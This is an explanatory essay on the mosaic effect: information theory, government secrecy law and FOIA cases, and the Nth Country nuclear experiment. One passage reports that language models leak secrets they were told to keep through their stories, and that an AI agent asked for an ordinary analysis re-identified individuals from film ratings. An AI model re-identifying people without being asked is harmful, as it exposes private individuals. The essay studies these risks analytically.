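# The mosaic effect and harm assembled from individually harmless information

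## What the mosaic effect is

The mosaic effect occurs when individually harmless pieces of information reveal something harmful, or make it possible, once someone combines them. The name compares each piece to a mosaic tile, which doesn't show the picture on its own. Secrecy officers, statistical offices and the companies that run AI assistants all face this problem because they usually decide what to release one item at a time.

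For example, a company tells its staff that the five people in one team earn $50,000 on average. A month later Dana joins the team, nobody else's pay changes, and the company announces that the new average for six people is $52,000. Neither average alone reveals anyone's pay, but together they reveal Dana's. The team's total pay rose from $250,000 (five times $50,000) to $312,000 (six times $52,000), so Dana's salary is $62,000.

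The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to publish their data. Its *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) defines the mosaic effect as the risk that a collection of data will compromise a protected interest, such as privacy, national security or law enforcement, when someone combines it with other available information. Lawyers call the same idea the "mosaic theory". *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) traces it to intelligence work, where items of little or no use to whoever holds them become significant when combined.

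Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact but becomes controversial when a government uses it as an argument, for instance to withhold records it would otherwise release. Part of the trouble is that research and journalism also depend on combining harmless facts. The Centre for Humanitarian Data notes in *Exploring the Mosaic Effect on HDX Datasets* that linking aid surveys can produce useful insight but can also expose where members of an ethnic minority live. Banning combination would therefore be absurd, and the practical question is how much combined information is too much and whether anyone can tell in advance.

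### Facts, identities and acts

"Harm" covers three different outcomes, which discussions of the mosaic effect often don't distinguish. In the payroll example, combining information reveals a hidden fact. Combining information can also re-identify a person, as when someone uses a birth date and a postcode to put a name back on a medical record. The diagnosis may already have been visible, but linking it to a person causes the harm.

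Combining harmless information can also make a harmful act possible. In *NCSC Technical Report - 005*, a 1990s guide to database security from the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues give the example of a communications network. News that one circuit has failed is not sensitive, and an adversary can do little with knowledge of one or two failures. But a list of every failed circuit may show that the network temporarily depends on a single point, which the adversary can then attack.

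The difference between revealing a hidden fact or identity and enabling an act matters to anyone writing a rule. A tester can check whether a set of pieces reveals a fact or identity because there is a right answer. Whether the pieces enable an act depends on who holds them. A complete repair manual, for example, does little for someone without tools or training. It is also possible that every piece is public and no secret exists, in which case methods built to protect secrets have nothing to measure.

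### Additive and complementary pieces

Pieces of information also differ in how they combine. Information theory describes this exactly, using a quantity called mutual information. The mutual information between two things is the average amount, measured in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a person waiting for the result of a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, so seeing the coin gives them one bit of information. If the mutual information between two things is zero, learning one does not change the odds of the other.

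In the simplest case, the contributions add up. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) describes a target with four equally likely values and two pieces that each supply half the information needed to identify it. Suppose a key is hidden in one of four rooms, two upstairs and two downstairs. One piece gives the floor and the other gives the side of the house. Each supplies one bit, and together they supply two. Because these pieces are additive, a reviewer can measure each one's share, keep a running total, and stop at any chosen amount.

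Complementary pieces contribute little or nothing until the others are present. The term follows *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018), which uses "complementary information" for what only a combination supplies. The standard example needs just two coins. Let X and Y be fair, independent flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let the secret S be X XOR Y ("exclusive or"), which is 0 when the flips match and 1 when they differ. There are four equally likely cases:

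| X | Y | S = X XOR Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who learns that X is 0 can strike out the bottom two rows. In the two that remain, S is 0 once and 1 once, so the odds are still even. The same happens if X is 1, and the table works the same way for Y. Someone who learns both flips knows the row, and therefore knows S. In symbols:

I(S;X) = 0, I(S;Y) = 0, but I(S;X,Y) = 1 bit.

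The general formula gives the same result. For two quantities A and B, it sums p(a,b) × log₂[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))] over all their possible values. For S and X, each of the four pairs of values has probability 1/4, and the separate probabilities also multiply to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Every ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum is zero bits. For S and the pair (X,Y), each of the four possible cases has probability 1/4, but the separate probabilities multiply to 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Every ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1, so the four terms of 1/4 sum to one bit.

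Suppose a reviewer deciding whether X is safe to release checks whether it discloses anything about S, and correctly concludes that it doesn't. A second reviewer correctly concludes the same about Y. Both pieces are released, and together they disclose S. Neither reviewer made a mistake, so reviewing each piece more carefully on its own would not have prevented this. The danger also doesn't have to build up gradually. If S records whether the number of heads in ten coin flips is odd or even, someone who knows nine of the flips still knows nothing about S until they learn the tenth.

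US judge Sentelle expressed the opposite intuition in a dispute over whether police needed a warrant to track a car for weeks on public roads. He reasoned that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in any single movement on the highway, and that, in words quoted by Lawfare, "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." He was making a point about legal expectations. His statement is correct arithmetic, but it would be false as a claim about information, as the two coins show.

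Real collections are rarely at either extreme. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) describes a mixed case in which each of two pieces supplies one bit alone but the pair supplies three, so a reviewer who added the separate amounts would undercount by one bit. Repetition leads to overcounting, because two pieces that disclose the same one-bit fact disclose only one bit together. The sum can also be correct when the pieces are not additive. Griffith and Koch construct an example in which the two errors cancel, so the separate amounts add up exactly to the total even though one bit of the target is available only from the pair.

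A more realistic case is a task that requires both pieces of information, where the target is 1 only if both coins show 1. Either coin alone now supplies about 0.31 bits, because a 0 rules out a target of 1 and a 1 raises its probability from one in four to one in two. The pair supplies about 0.81 bits, which by Griffith and Koch's calculation is 0.19 more than the sum of the two separate amounts. A reviewer who checked each piece separately would notice that it reveals something about the target, but would underestimate how much the two reveal together.

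### Auxiliary information

To work out Dana's salary from the two averages, the colleague also had to know that Dana was the only newcomer. The company never announced this, but everyone in the office knew it. Auxiliary information is anything that the person combining the pieces already knows or can get elsewhere.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, illustrate the effect with a parable. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Somebody knows that Terry Gross, the radio interviewer, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact discloses little on its own, but combined with the published average it reveals Gross's exact height, even if she is not in the database.

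Dwork and Naor then prove that the difficulty is general. Under fairly mild conditions, for any data release from which readers learn something new, there is some auxiliary information that is useless alone but exposes a secret when combined with the release. The proof uses XOR again, this time to combine the secret, bit by bit, with a string of random-looking bits that a reader can derive from the published data. The result looks like a series of coin flips to anyone without the data, but a reader of the data can reverse the XOR and recover the secret. Dwork and Naor concede that an adversary who holds exactly this string is "arguably contrived". The theorem rules out any guarantee that a useful release can never be combined with other information to expose a secret, though it does not show that such adversaries are common. Dwork and Naor attribute the obstacle to "usefulness itself".

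Database designers had faced a practical version of this problem earlier, and many adopted what Ashby and colleagues call a closed-world assumption, under which an adversary reasons only from what the database contains. The assumption makes the problem tractable, but real adversaries also use common knowledge and expertise in the subject. OMB goes to the other extreme and tells agencies to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source" before they release anything potentially sensitive. No agency could do this in full, and the review would never be finished, because whether a record is harmless depends on what else is available at the time. OMB's *M-13-13*, the 2013 memo that the current guidance replaced, already warned that a later publication by somebody else can make a harmless record identifying.

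### Supplying pieces and assembling them

In the payroll story, the company supplied the pieces and a colleague assembled them. An AI assistant can do either. It supplies pieces when it answers a series of separate questions and leaves the user to combine the answers. It can also supply them unintentionally. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them for a story. A second model then saw two stories written with different secrets and tried to pick the one that matched a given word. The stories leaked information because the models steered away from the word they were hiding, and this avoidance was detectable. Short jokes did not leak in this way. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a model can correctly refuse to disclose a secret while its harmless outputs still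 carry some information about it.

An AI assistant assembles information when it draws a conclusion from pieces that the user provides or asks it to find. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a noisy fragment of someone's film ratings and asked them to find the matching history among 1,000 anonymous ones. When the fragment covered only two films, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for one running on Claude 4.5 and 56.0% to 60.2% for an older hand-built method. In a separate test, more relevant to the mosaic effect, the user asked for an ordinary analysis and never mentioned identifying anyone, but Claude 4.5 still named the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

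The two roles give an assistant different chances to notice a problem. When it supplies pieces, it sees the current requests but not the user's auxiliary information, and it may not see requests from earlier conversations if it keeps no record of them. When it assembles the pieces, it sees all of them at once and could in principle recognise the whole. But it may have supplied none of them, so a limit on its answers to single questions would never have applied.

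### Four choices behind every threshold

An aggregation threshold is a rule, set in advance, for when a combination of pieces of information counts as harmful. Writing one involves four choices, which the example of the network with the failed circuits illustrates.

1. What counts as a piece? It could be one failed circuit, or one failed site with all its circuits. The same breakdown may count as one piece under the second rule and as twenty under the first.
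2. Whose pieces does the rule count together? It might cover one technician's queries, or those of everyone at the same contractor. If it counts each person separately, two people with half the list each stay under the limit and can compare notes at lunch.
3. Over what window does it count? A circuit that engineers repaired last month says little about where the network is weak today, so a short window may do. A staff directory goes out of date slowly and needs a longer one.
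4. At what level does action follow? The level can be a number of pieces, a total of their estimated shares or a particular combination. The action could be anything from a second look to a refusal.

The fourth choice tends to get the attention because it sets the number, but a limit of ten is meaningless until the other three choices define what is counted, for whom and over what period.

All four also depend on knowing what the rule is meant to protect, which is often unclear. Ashby and colleagues discuss the traditional example of an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole even though each entry is unclassified. The secret might be the size of the agency, the strength of a particular department or the names of employees with special skills. A simple count of entries would be enough to protect the agency's size, since every entry matters equally, but if the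 secret is the names of the special employees, a handful of entries could be too many and a thousand others irrelevant. They report the same difficulty with a list of US Army units, where it was hard to get anyone to say how many units could appear together before the list became secret. They add that some researchers at the time regarded rules based on the size of a collection as fundamentally unsound.

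## Classifying a compilation of unclassified facts

No single entry in an intelligence agency's telephone book is secret, so officials who want to keep the book secret need a legal basis. In the United States they have two. A presidential order lets them classify a compilation, which is a collection of unclassified items that together reveal something more. Courts have also let agencies withhold single facts because somebody might combine them with others. The main court rulings predate the current order and determine how much proof a judge will ask for.

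### What the courts let agencies withhold

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *Halkin v. Helms* in 1978. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, along with officials of four other agencies and three telegraph and cable companies. They alleged that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The agency had monitored foreign signals in one operation and collected the telegrams entering and leaving the United States in another. It searched both for names on watchlists, which included about 1,200 Americans over the years.

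To win, the plaintiffs had to show that the NSA had acquired their messages. The Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny this and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The plaintiffs replied that a simple yes or no would not reveal which circuits the NSA monitored, or how.

The judges called this argument naive because people who exchange messages know which circuits carried them, so a foreign government that had corresponded with several plaintiffs could compare the NSA's answers. Suppose it wrote to two of them by one cable and to a third by another, and the NSA admitted acquiring the first two people's messages but not the third's. The government could then guess which cable the NSA was tapping. The auxiliary information here is the correspondents' knowledge of how they sent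 their messages.

The judges then went further than this reasoning required. They compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" out of thousands of innocuous-looking pieces. They quoted another appeals court, which had said in 1972 that "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone who knows the wider scene, and that judges are poorly equipped to review such decisions. They therefore gave the Secretary's claim "utmost deference" and asked only whether disclosure carried a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. They had also read the government's secret affidavits, which they thought supported the claim.

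Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that much of the story was already public. Congressional committees had described the telegram operation at length, and in another lawsuit the government had admitted acquiring six of a plaintiff's messages. The trial judge had heard the NSA's secret testimony and still ordered the government to answer about the telegrams. Bazelon, who had also read the secret affidavits, accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief".

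This disagreement points to a difficulty in any mosaic argument. Earlier disclosures can make a new piece of information harmless because they have already revealed the secret, or more dangerous because they supply the missing pieces. The panel held that an admission in one case did not bind the government in another, but it did not determine which effect the earlier disclosures had.

Two years later, in *Halperin v. CIA*, the same court applied the idea to legal fees. As Schulhofer recounts in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*, the plaintiffs asked how much the CIA had paid in such fees. They sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The court accepted that there was no apparent way for the figures to endanger national security, but it let the CIA withhold them because,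 like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, they might help somebody identify a covert transaction when combined with other small leads.

The Supreme Court gave this reasoning national authority in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme that from 1953 to 1966 paid outside researchers to study how chemical, biological and radiological materials might control human behaviour. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part, and many of the people involved did not know that the CIA was paying. A lawyer, John Sims, and a physician, Sidney Wolfe, asked for the grant proposals, the contracts and the names. The CIA released the proposals and contracts and named 59 institutions that had consented to be named, but withheld the names of 21 others and of every researcher.

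A 1947 statute made the CIA's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods". The Court decided that anyone who supplied information the agency needed for its intelligence work counted as a source, including the researchers. It applied mosaic reasoning to their institutions, because someone familiar with the research could often work out from the university who had done it. The Court therefore let the director withhold "superficially innocuous information" that might lead to a source. It accepted this reasoning for all the withheld institutions together, although a researcher is much easier to identify at a college with one specialist in the field than at a university with thirty.

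Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the outcome but noted that the CIA had once classified the researchers' names and then chosen to declassify them. The trial judge postponed the disclosure order so that the CIA could classify them again, but it refused. By relying on the 1947 statute instead, the agency avoided having to show that disclosure would cause any damage. So although the Supreme Court endorsed the mosaic argument in *Sims*, the CIA did not have to satisfy the test for classifying a compilation.

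### The test for a compilation

That test is in section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, cited it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

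A compilation must meet the same standards for classification as any other secret. As Perlin (2020) summarises them in *Defense and Deference*, an official with the authority to classify must make the decision, and the government must own, produce or control the information. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of a protected system. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

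Suppose a government laboratory will test a new radar on certain nights in March. It posts a staff roster and a fuel delivery schedule, and neither mentions the tests.

| Document | Dates in March |
|---|---|
| Roster: radar crew works late | 4, 9, 11, 17, 19, 26 |
| Schedule: generator fuel arrives | 4, 6, 11, 13, 19, 24 |
| Dates in both | 4, 11, 19 |

The crew also works late on repairs, and the generator also powers other equipment, so each document contains dates unrelated to the tests. But a test needs both the crew and fresh fuel, and only three dates appear in both documents.

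A classifier first writes down what the documents reveal together, which is that the tests will probably take place on March 4, 11 and 19. Neither document reveals this alone, because the roster and the delivery schedule each leave six possible nights. The classifier then asks whether the three dates would qualify as a secret if they were written down on their own. They would if an official could explain the damage, for instance that a foreign government could aim its receivers at the laboratory on those nights. In that case the official may classify a folder that holds both documents, while the roster on the noticeboard and the schedule at the gate stay unclassified.

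Someone who compares the roster with the canteen menu may discover that the crew works late whenever the canteen serves fish. Neither document reveals this additional relationship on its own, but disclosing it would do no damage, so nobody may classify it. If the delivery schedule has an entry reading "fuel for radar test", that entry reveals the secret by itself, and the official should classify the schedule rather than apply the compilation rule.

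Applying the rule requires judgement even in this small example. The roster alone narrowed the possible nights from 31 to six, so an official could reasonably argue that it had already revealed part of the secret. The inference also depends on the reader knowing that tests need fresh fuel, and section 1.7(e) does not specify how much outside knowledge to assume.

The section also sets no numerical threshold. It applies when a compilation reveals a new secret, and it leaves officials to decide whose requests to count together and over what period. This is workable when the documents are already together in one folder. It helps much less when an official must decide today whether to release the roster and a different office may release the delivery schedule next year. *Halkin*, *Halperin* and *Sims* all involved this harder situation, in which the government withheld one piece because someone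 else might have the rest.

### Operation Mosaic

An agency could test how often harmless releases combine into something sensitive. In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, published an article describing a "test" called Operation Mosaic. According to the D.C. Circuit's December 2019 decision in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, Webster discussed how a requester could learn about the bureau's sources and investigations by combining innocuous records released under FOIA with those released at another time, or with personal knowledge. Webster thought the effect was perhaps greatest in the FBI's work on organised crime and foreign counterintelligence.

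Ryan Shapiro used FOIA to ask for the FBI's files on the test. A preliminary search listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive, but the FBI then told him it had no records to give him because the files were either unrelated or destroyed. A separate text search for "Operation Mosaic" produced five hits. Two concerned a human-trafficking operation in which "Mosaic" was part of a business's name. The FBI described the other three only as containing "counterintelligence and organized crime information".

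The judges noticed that these were the areas Webster had singled out, and they sent the case back for a fuller explanation. They also wanted to know how the bureau had concluded that files on its own list were irrelevant, and how it knew that others no longer existed.

They ruled on whether the FBI's explanations were adequate and did not assess the test or the theory behind it. The opinion does not give a success rate, identify who tried to combine the records, or describe any rule the bureau adopted afterwards. Operation Mosaic's only evidence about the mosaic effect is therefore a director's statement that the bureau had looked and found a problem.

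### Whether anyone can refute a mosaic claim

Pozen accepts that the mosaic theory is essentially valid but argues that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways, and more aggressively since the attacks of September 11, 2001. An agency claims that a record might be harmful when combined with other information, but it will not identify that information because doing so could cause the same harm. Neither the requester nor the judge can prove that no such information exists, and the agency is in the best position to know, so the easiest course for the judge is to defer to it. Pozen argues for greater judicial scrutiny instead.

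Dwork and Naor's theorem strengthens this objection. It implies that nearly every useful record might combine with something to expose a secret, so that possibility alone gives an official no reason to withhold one record and release another. The official could distinguish them by how likely the combination is and how much harm it would do.

This is why Jaffer's distinction between the theory as a fact and the theory as an argument matters in court. Governments have used the argument to withhold records, to collect information that people would otherwise keep private, and to silence people who would otherwise have a right to speak, as when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Critics of long-term location tracking have used the same reasoning against the government.

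Schulhofer gives examples of how far judges have accepted this argument. In 2005, trial courts let the CIA withhold its total budget for 1947 and intelligence briefings prepared for President Lyndon Johnson. In another case, an appeals court agreed with the CIA that it need not release any of its information from public sources, because its own reviewer "may miss some clue that foreign intelligence services would catch". By that reasoning, an agency can withhold a record even after its own experts have examined it and found nothing harmful in it.

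The government replies that only the agency sees the wider picture. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Sims*, writing that the director must be familiar with "the whole picture" and that judges are not. It added that merely explaining why a fact must stay secret can help a foreign intelligence service. The argument has considerable merit, because a judge does not know what a foreign service already holds, and an agency that had to list the missing pieces in open court would reveal them to the adversary.

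But the reply does not fully support the government's position. In *Halkin* the judges explained in a public opinion, without identifying a single circuit, how a foreign government could work out from yes-or-no answers which circuits were monitored. Other agencies could likewise describe what kind of piece is missing, who might have it and what the combination would reveal, and a judge could read the rest in private.

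Congress has rejected the view that judges are unfit for the task. In 1974, over President Ford's veto, it told courts to decide for themselves whether records that an agency withholds as classified are "in fact properly classified". The accompanying report also asked courts to give agencies' affidavits substantial weight, and many judges came to give the affidavits much more weight than that. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 1*, a 2009 guide to the FOIA exemption for classified records, cites a D.C. Circuit standard under which agencies need little proof "beyond a plausible assertion".

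Perlin found that the quality of an agency's explanation had no statistically significant effect on whether courts upheld withholding under this exemption. Courts upheld it 76.2% of the time even when the explanation was substandard. The study covers classified records in general, so it does not show how courts treat mosaic claims in particular. But agencies have little reason to spell out an inference when a vague explanation usually succeeds.

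In a case Perlin discusses, the *Washington Post* asked in 1981 for records of the failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the resulting lawsuit covered 2,000 documents. Seven years into the litigation, a court-appointed examiner questioned some of the withholdings in a sample. The Department of Defense looked again and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report.

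Perlin proposes a probability requirement, under which the government would have to estimate how likely harm is instead of asserting only that it could follow. For a mosaic claim, the estimate would combine several probabilities. In a hypothetical case, an agency might estimate a 50% chance that an adversary holds the other pieces, a 20% chance that an adversary who holds them would connect them with this record, and a 50% chance that serious damage would follow. Multiplying these gives a 5% risk. A judge could question each figure separately, or ask why the agency had released a different record with a risk of 10%.

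Few of these numbers could ever be checked, because when a record stays secret, nobody learns whether releasing it would have caused harm. An agency could exaggerate for years before anyone noticed. A judge would still have to decide whether 5% is too high, which depends on how bad the damage would be and how much the public would gain from the record.

### AI tools that combine released records

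AI makes records easier to combine, which gives agencies a new argument for withholding them. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), makes this case in a graduate thesis, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, which Seldon described in *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, an April 2026 article in Homeland Security Today. Simmons argues that Congress designed FOIA for a world of paper, but agencies now release data in bulk and AI can analyse many releases together.

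Simmons is particularly concerned about the "blind requester" principle, under which people do not have to explain why they want a record. Simmons says sophisticated actors use large requests and strategic lawsuits to reconstruct sensitive law-enforcement databases from the data agencies release. Because an agency may not ask about purpose, it will struggle to tell a coordinated effort from unrelated people with similar interests, which makes it hard to choose whose requests to count together.

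The danger is plausible, because the agents that Ko and colleagues tested were good at matching a fragment of film ratings to one person's history. But Simmons wants to modernise FOIA to account for aggregation and inference, and a broad change of that kind could give agencies such as ICE an even stronger version of the claim that Pozen considers unfalsifiable. If an agency is allowed to assume that an AI system can combine any pieces of information, it could use that assumption to withhold almost any record.

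Simmons also recommends that agencies use AI themselves to assess the risk before they release data. Most of the FOIA tools that Lindsey Wilkinson describes for the news site FedScoop do simpler jobs, such as redacting text, masking audio and checking whether a document is relevant to a request. Wilkinson quotes Kunkler, who doubts that AI can make the decisions FOIA requires of agencies.

Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, called for more AI in declassification and cited the quick release of records on President Kennedy's assassination as a success. The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that this release exposed hundreds of Social Security numbers, even though the National Archives had software that could redact them automatically. A Social Security number is sensitive on its own and easy for software to find. Checking for a mosaic effect is a larger job because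 the reviewer must also consider what every other office has released.

An AI review could, however, make some mosaic claims testable. An agency could give a model everything already public and see whether it works out the secret, then add the disputed record and try again. In the radar example, the model would get the roster first, and then the roster with the delivery schedule. If it found the test dates only on the second attempt, the agency would have evidence to show a judge in private. If it failed both times, that would be weaker evidence that the schedule is harmless, because a foreign intelligence service may hold unpublished information that the agency does not know about.

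## The hydrogen bomb article and the Nth Country Experiment

In *Halkin*, *Halperin* and *Sims*, the government was deciding whether to release records it already held. In 1979 it went to court over an article that a freelance writer had put together without seeing any classified documents.

Howard Morland was a former Air Force pilot with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He opposed nuclear weapons and thought that secrecy kept the public from debating them. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned an article from him, and over six months he worked out how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the Kirkus review of his 1981 book about the affair, he used encyclopedia articles, basic college physics books, technical articles, interviews with scientists and government-approved visits to weapons plants. Edward Teller, who wrote one of the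 encyclopedia articles, had worked out the key design concept with Stanislaw Ulam in 1951 (Wilson, 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*).

The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

### What the government said the article revealed

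Judge Robert Warren decided *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) in a federal district court in Wisconsin. The government argued that the article contained a core of information nobody had published. It also argued that public information can become secret once somebody has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it, because the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time.

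These claims are hard to separate. Morland could have inferred a concept that was new to the literature by combining public sources, which would be an example of the mosaic effect, or an interviewee could have let it slip, which would be an ordinary leak. Warren did not determine which had happened.

The experts disagreed about how hard the inference was. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore for the government that the public literature did not contain the design concepts in the manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, swore for the magazine that any competent physicist could derive them from Teller's encyclopedia article. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable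 design, and none had managed it. When a draft of Morland's article reached him, he sent it to the Department of Energy.

### The born secret rule and the injunction

The test for classifying a compilation could not have applied to Morland, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has no such limit. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material for energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Act treats such information as classified from the moment of its creation, without any decision by an official, even if an undergraduate works it out alone. This is the "born secret" rule. The Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with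 reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

The rule avoids the question of how much combined information is too much by covering the whole subject. Officials have still had to draw a line within it. Under notices from 1967 and 1972, research on new ways to separate isotopes can stay unclassified until it shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of nuclear material. This threshold is fixed beforehand and depends on what the research could achieve rather than how many facts it contains, though someone still has to judge what is reasonable and practical.

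Warren granted the injunction, although to his knowledge no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. Even if some of the information was public, he wrote, Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant, and had to ask the right questions or make good guesses.

Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a team of able scientists. But he worried that it might save a medium-sized country time, as a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave an example from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on the nuclear chain reaction left a seemingly elementary idea out of their equation and nobody noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that some 26 years after the first American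 hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one.

Warren compared the two possible mistakes without estimating how much time the article would save. A wrongful injunction would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct it, while a wrongful refusal "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The problem with this reasoning is that it can justify suppression at almost any probability. If the possible harm is large enough, a one-in-a-million chance is as sufficient as a one-in-ten chance, and Warren did not say how likely he thought the harm was.

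### Why the government dropped the case

The injunction lasted six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed government reports on hydrogen bombs on the library shelves at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Warren refused to lift the injunction, reasoning that officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Scientists at Argonne complained to a senator that the government had tacitly confirmed in its own affidavits that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources.

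Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to another senator. He had worked from public sources and had not seen Morland's article. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published the letter on September 16, 1979, and the government abandoned the case because an injunction could no longer keep the information secret. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, dismissed the case on October 1. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, and a month later Morland published corrections that drew partly on what he had learned during the lawsuit. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can suppress an article assembled from public sources.

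### Three physicists at Livermore

Warren and the experts were arguing about how hard it is to assemble weapons knowledge from public sources. Fifteen years earlier, Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had run an experiment on a similar question about the simpler fission bomb, the kind the United States used in 1945. Intelligence analysts used the term "Nth country problem" for the possibility that an unknown number of further countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The laboratory wanted to know whether a small country could design a bomb without access to secrets.

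The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has pieced together what happened. In the spring of 1964 Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team could read anything in the open literature and had unclassified computing and technical support. They held security clearances because any design they invented would be classified under the born secret rule, but they had to avoid all contact with existing secrets.

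The committee that supervised the physicists communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that a conversation might leak information through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". An expert's wince could tell a physicist something about a proposed idea, even if the expert said nothing.

Livermore expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory staged a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. Frank later told officials in classified briefings that the experiment had succeeded. According to Dobson, Frank told the designers that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

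The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) is not convinced, noting in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that censors removed nearly everything in the report that would show whether the design worked. In the surviving fragments of the laboratory's critique, two reviewers wrote that Livermore's calculations disagreed with the designers' figures and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. "The same order of magnitude" could cover anything from a small fraction of the Hiroshima explosion to several times its size. Wellerstein suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

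Frank's briefing is evidence, which Wellerstein could not find in the summary report, that the laboratory regarded the project as a success. Nobody outside the government knows what standard the laboratory used for success. The physicists seem to have produced a serious design, but it is much less certain that the design would have performed as they predicted.

The experiment also doesn't show that anybody could have done the same. When an official asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested that they would not. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Zhang and Henderson quote John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 and drew a very different lesson: "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could." But Wellerstein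 notes that critics doubted such homemade designs would work, for the same reason that he doubts Livermore's would.

### What a paper design leaves out

The hypothetical country in the experiment would still have needed plutonium. According to the National Security Archive, the laboratory estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in dollars of the time, and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. This was the project's main expense, and the Archive considers access to such material still the greatest barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons.

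Engineering is another gap. The report apparently contained enough detail for a machine shop to make the device, but somebody would still have had to shape and assemble dangerous materials without getting killed. Frank told his audiences that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to pass on than documents. Historians call the missing skill "tacit knowledge", which people acquire through practice and by working beside others who already have it.

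The designers also could not learn from tests. Wellerstein explains that the United States and the Soviet Union were confident in their weapons because they had used thousands of nuclear explosions to correct their equations. Dobson and Selden thought their own design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. This supports Warren's view that Morland's article was not a do-it-yourself guide.

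### Whether assembling public facts adds danger

The defendants in the *Progressive* case argued that information "readily available to any diligent seeker" is not worth protecting. Hansen's letter is good evidence for this, and so is the Nth Country Experiment, at least when the seeker is a government that can hire able physicists and wait three years. Warren disagreed, holding that finding and combining the right facts takes skill and time, so anyone who does it for somebody else makes a real contribution.

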